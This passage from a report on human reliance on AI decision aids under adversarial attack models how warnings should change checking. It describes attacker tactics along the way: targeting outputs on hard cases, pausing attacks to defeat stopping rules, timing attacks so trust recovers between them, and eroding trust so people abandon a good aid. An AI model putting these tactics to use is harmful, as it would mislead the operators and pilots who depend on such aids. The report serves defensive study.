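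Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models how long someone should spend checking an AI system's work. In his main example, finding an error takes five minutes on average, repairing it takes ten, and missing it wastes 600 minutes. If a warning of an attack raised the expected error rate from 10 to 22 per cent, the best checking time would rise from about 12 minutes to 16. With that extra checking, the share of tasks with an undetected error would stay at about 0.85 per cent.

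In the same example, people lose 33.5 minutes per task if they underestimate the error rate tenfold, but only 7 if they overestimate it tenfold. Lijo assumes in his model that people respond to doubt by checking more, not by abandoning the aid, so this difference may not justify alarming warnings. He tested the model on an AI reviewer, not on people. When he told the reviewer that errors were ten times rarer than they were, it let a wrong figure through in 22.5 per cent of documents, compared with none when he told it the true rate.

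A warning may not change what an operator should do if some errors lose more points than others. Suppose that half the labels say hostile and half say friendly, and that both kinds are equally likely to be wrong. Following a false hostile label loses 180 points and following a false friendly one loses 20, so the average loss is still 100. The operator can either follow a label or give up 15 points for a perfect check. The operator should then check a hostile label if the chance of error is above 8.3 per cent, and a friendly label only if it is above 75 per cent. If the chance of error stays between those two figures, the operator should check every hostile label and no friendly ones, both before and after the warning.

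A targeted attack can reverse the advice about where to trust the aid. Suppose the attacker still tries to reverse 30 of every 100 outputs and succeeds half the time, but chooses them all from the half of the aircraft that the operator finds harder. The aid's average accuracy is still 78 per cent, but it is now 90 per cent on the easier aircraft, where the operator should follow it, and 66 per cent on the harder ones, where it is barely better than the operator. After a random attack, the operator should instead doubt the aid on the easier aircraft and follow it on the harder ones. An operator who is told only the overall error rate cannot know which policy is right.

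The operator also has to decide when to stop checking every output. Checking them all is no longer worthwhile once the error rate is below 15 per cent. If errors occur at random, 19 correct outputs in a row are enough to conclude with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below that level. But an attacker who knows this can leave 19 outputs alone and then resume the attack.

### Missed attacks and false alarms

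Checking more outputs catches more false ones but wastes more effort on correct ones. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026), a paper on verifying the reasoning of language models, treats this as a problem of limiting wrong acceptances, wrong rejections and the number of resource-intensive checks. Reducing wrong acceptances and rejections may require more of these checks.

How far reliance should fall depends on how common attacks are and how much harm each kind of mistake does. *Human versus automation in responding to failures* gives a rule for deciding whether a person or a machine should watch for failures. The rule requires both, along with the rates of misses and false alarms.

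The three invented operators from the first section illustrate this. An attacker has reversed 10 of 100 outputs, and the aid also makes ordinary errors 10 per cent of the time. Each operator now checks the outputs they flag and follows the rest. An operator loses 100 points for each undetected error, and flags are unrelated to the aid's ordinary errors.

| | Outputs checked | Errors missed | Total loss if a check costs 15 | Total loss if a check costs 30 |
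|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows everything | 0 | 18 | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| No warning | 12 | 14.4 | 1,620 | 1,800 |
| Warned, doubts everything more | 56 | 6 | 1,440 | 2,280 |
| Warned, tells true from false better | 17 | 9.9 | 1,245 | 1,500 |
| Checks everything | 100 | 0 | 1,500 | 3,000 |

Even the warning that causes blanket doubt is useful when each check deducts 15 points, partly because the extra checks also catch ordinary errors. It does more harm than good when a check deducts more than about 19 points, or when attacks are rare. If the attacker had reversed only one output in 100, then even at 15 points per check, the operator with blanket doubt would lose about 1,280 points and the unwarned operator about 1,110.

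The extra false alarms that Biros and his colleagues found after just-in-time training could therefore have been acceptable in a job where manipulation was common and checking the data took little effort. They would be harder to justify if people rejected the suspect data without checking it.

### When the attacker wants distrust

An attacker can also benefit from driving people away from a good aid. In the worked example, an operator who abandons the aid makes 25 errors per 100 decisions instead of 10. To cause as many errors for an operator who keeps following the aid, the attacker would have to reverse about 19 per cent of its outputs for as long as the operator used it. A convincing rumour of an attack might be enough to make people abandon the aid. In Daly's experiment, participants with few aircraft to manage rejected most of the aid's sound recommendations after only reading about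 an attack.

Security researchers recognise undermining users' trust in a system as a form of attack. *Erode AI Model Integrity*, an entry in a catalogue kept by MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, describes degrading an AI system to "erode confidence in the system over time". The victims then waste money trying to repair the system and doing its work by hand. In the Oxford pilot study, Smith and colleagues likewise listed pushing crews to switch systems off as one of the methods available to an attacker.

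The most direct test is Lu, Li and colleagues' *Strategic Adversarial Attacks in AI-assisted Decision Making to Reduce Human Trust* (2023), in which 225 people identified birds in photographs with help from an AI system that was normally 96 per cent accurate. Participants gave their own answer, saw the AI's, and then gave a final one. The researchers altered five of the first 16 photographs so that the AI would misidentify the bird. For some participants they chose the five at random, and for others they chose birds that people tend to feel sure about. The last ten photographs were unaltered, and the AI identified all of them correctly.

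On those last ten, participants agreed with the AI less often if the earlier attacks had targeted the birds people felt sure about (*p* = .031). The AI was right on all ten, so every disagreement was a mistake. These participants also reported somewhat less trust in the AI (*p* = .07).

The effect was small, explaining about 2 per cent of the variation in agreement. A better measure of reliance is how often participants switched to the AI's answer after disagreeing with it, and this did not differ significantly. Everyone experienced attacks, so the experiment also cannot show how much the attacks reduced reliance overall.

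The result may reflect how much more readily people spot an AI's mistakes when they know the answer, rather than an irrational reaction to errors on easy tasks. Only about half of the random attacks would have fallen on birds that people felt sure about, so participants who faced random attacks probably noticed fewer errors and had less reason to doubt the AI. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 people used AI to make diagrams. More errors reduced use, but errors on easy tasks did not reduce it significantly more than errors on hard tasks, perhaps because people could see mistakes in the diagrams whether or not the task was hard.

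In their position paper *Human Factors Reshape Adversarial Analysis in Human-AI Decision-Making Systems*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2025) argue that visible errors "quickly erode" trust. This limits an attacker who wants to mislead people, because false outputs have no effect once nobody follows them. In their simulation of ten decisions, attacking two did more damage than attacking more. The most damaging plan was to attack the first and last decisions, so that correct outputs in between could restore trust.

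That simulation included no real people, and its rules made trust fall after bad outputs and recover after good ones. The simulated person was right 90 per cent of the time and the AI only 80 per cent, so abandoning the AI did no harm. When the aid is better than its user, as in the worked example, an attack that ends because people have stopped using the aid may have achieved its purpose.

Distrust can also spread when it isn't the attacker's goal. Fake satellite signals around conflict zones now trigger false terrain alarms in airliners. *Effects of Manipulated GNSS Signals on Aircraft and Mitigation Measures* (2025), a leaflet from IFALPA, the international federation of pilots' associations, warns that pilots who receive a false alarm may be tempted to disregard a real one later. The false signals can also suppress genuine alarms. A researcher who tracks the interference told CNN that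 it affects about 900 flights a day (Hunt, 2026, *How electronic warfare is sowing confusion in cockpits*). A commercial pilot told Hunt that crews sometimes have to silence the terrain alarms, as many of the Oxford pilots did in the simulator.

### What each kind of warning lets a person do

A general warning can give people a more accurate idea of the aid's overall error rate. They may then check everything, stop using the aid or carry on. People may also stop noticing the warning. In *The Transparency Trap*, participants rated the influence of an AI disclaimer at the top of the page at 3.11, almost the same as the 3.12 in the group with no disclaimer.

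A specific warning lets people focus their checks on the outputs most likely to be wrong, as the best of the three invented operators does. If the flags in the table came from a detector, 12 per cent of the unflagged outputs would still be wrong. That is below the 18 per cent for all outputs during the attack, so the absence of a flag is mildly reassuring, but it is above the 10 per cent before it.

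Blanchard and colleagues also distinguish warnings about a category of cases, which are useful when nobody can identify the individual false outputs. EASA's *Global Navigation Satellite System Outage and Alterations* (2026), a bulletin from the European Union's aviation regulator, is an example. It refers airlines to a list of regions where interference is common and recommends that crews flying near them check their position against navigation aids that do not use satellites and be ready to switch to other procedures. On 25 November 2026, the airspace around Ankara was at the top of EASA's list.

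Crews can therefore keep using satellite navigation elsewhere and save the extra checks for where they are most likely to matter. But the list cannot cover every attack, and a false signal can affect an aircraft's systems long after the aircraft has left the region. The recommended check also requires an independent source, so EASA advises airlines to make sure before entering an affected area that their backup systems work and do not rely on satellite signals.
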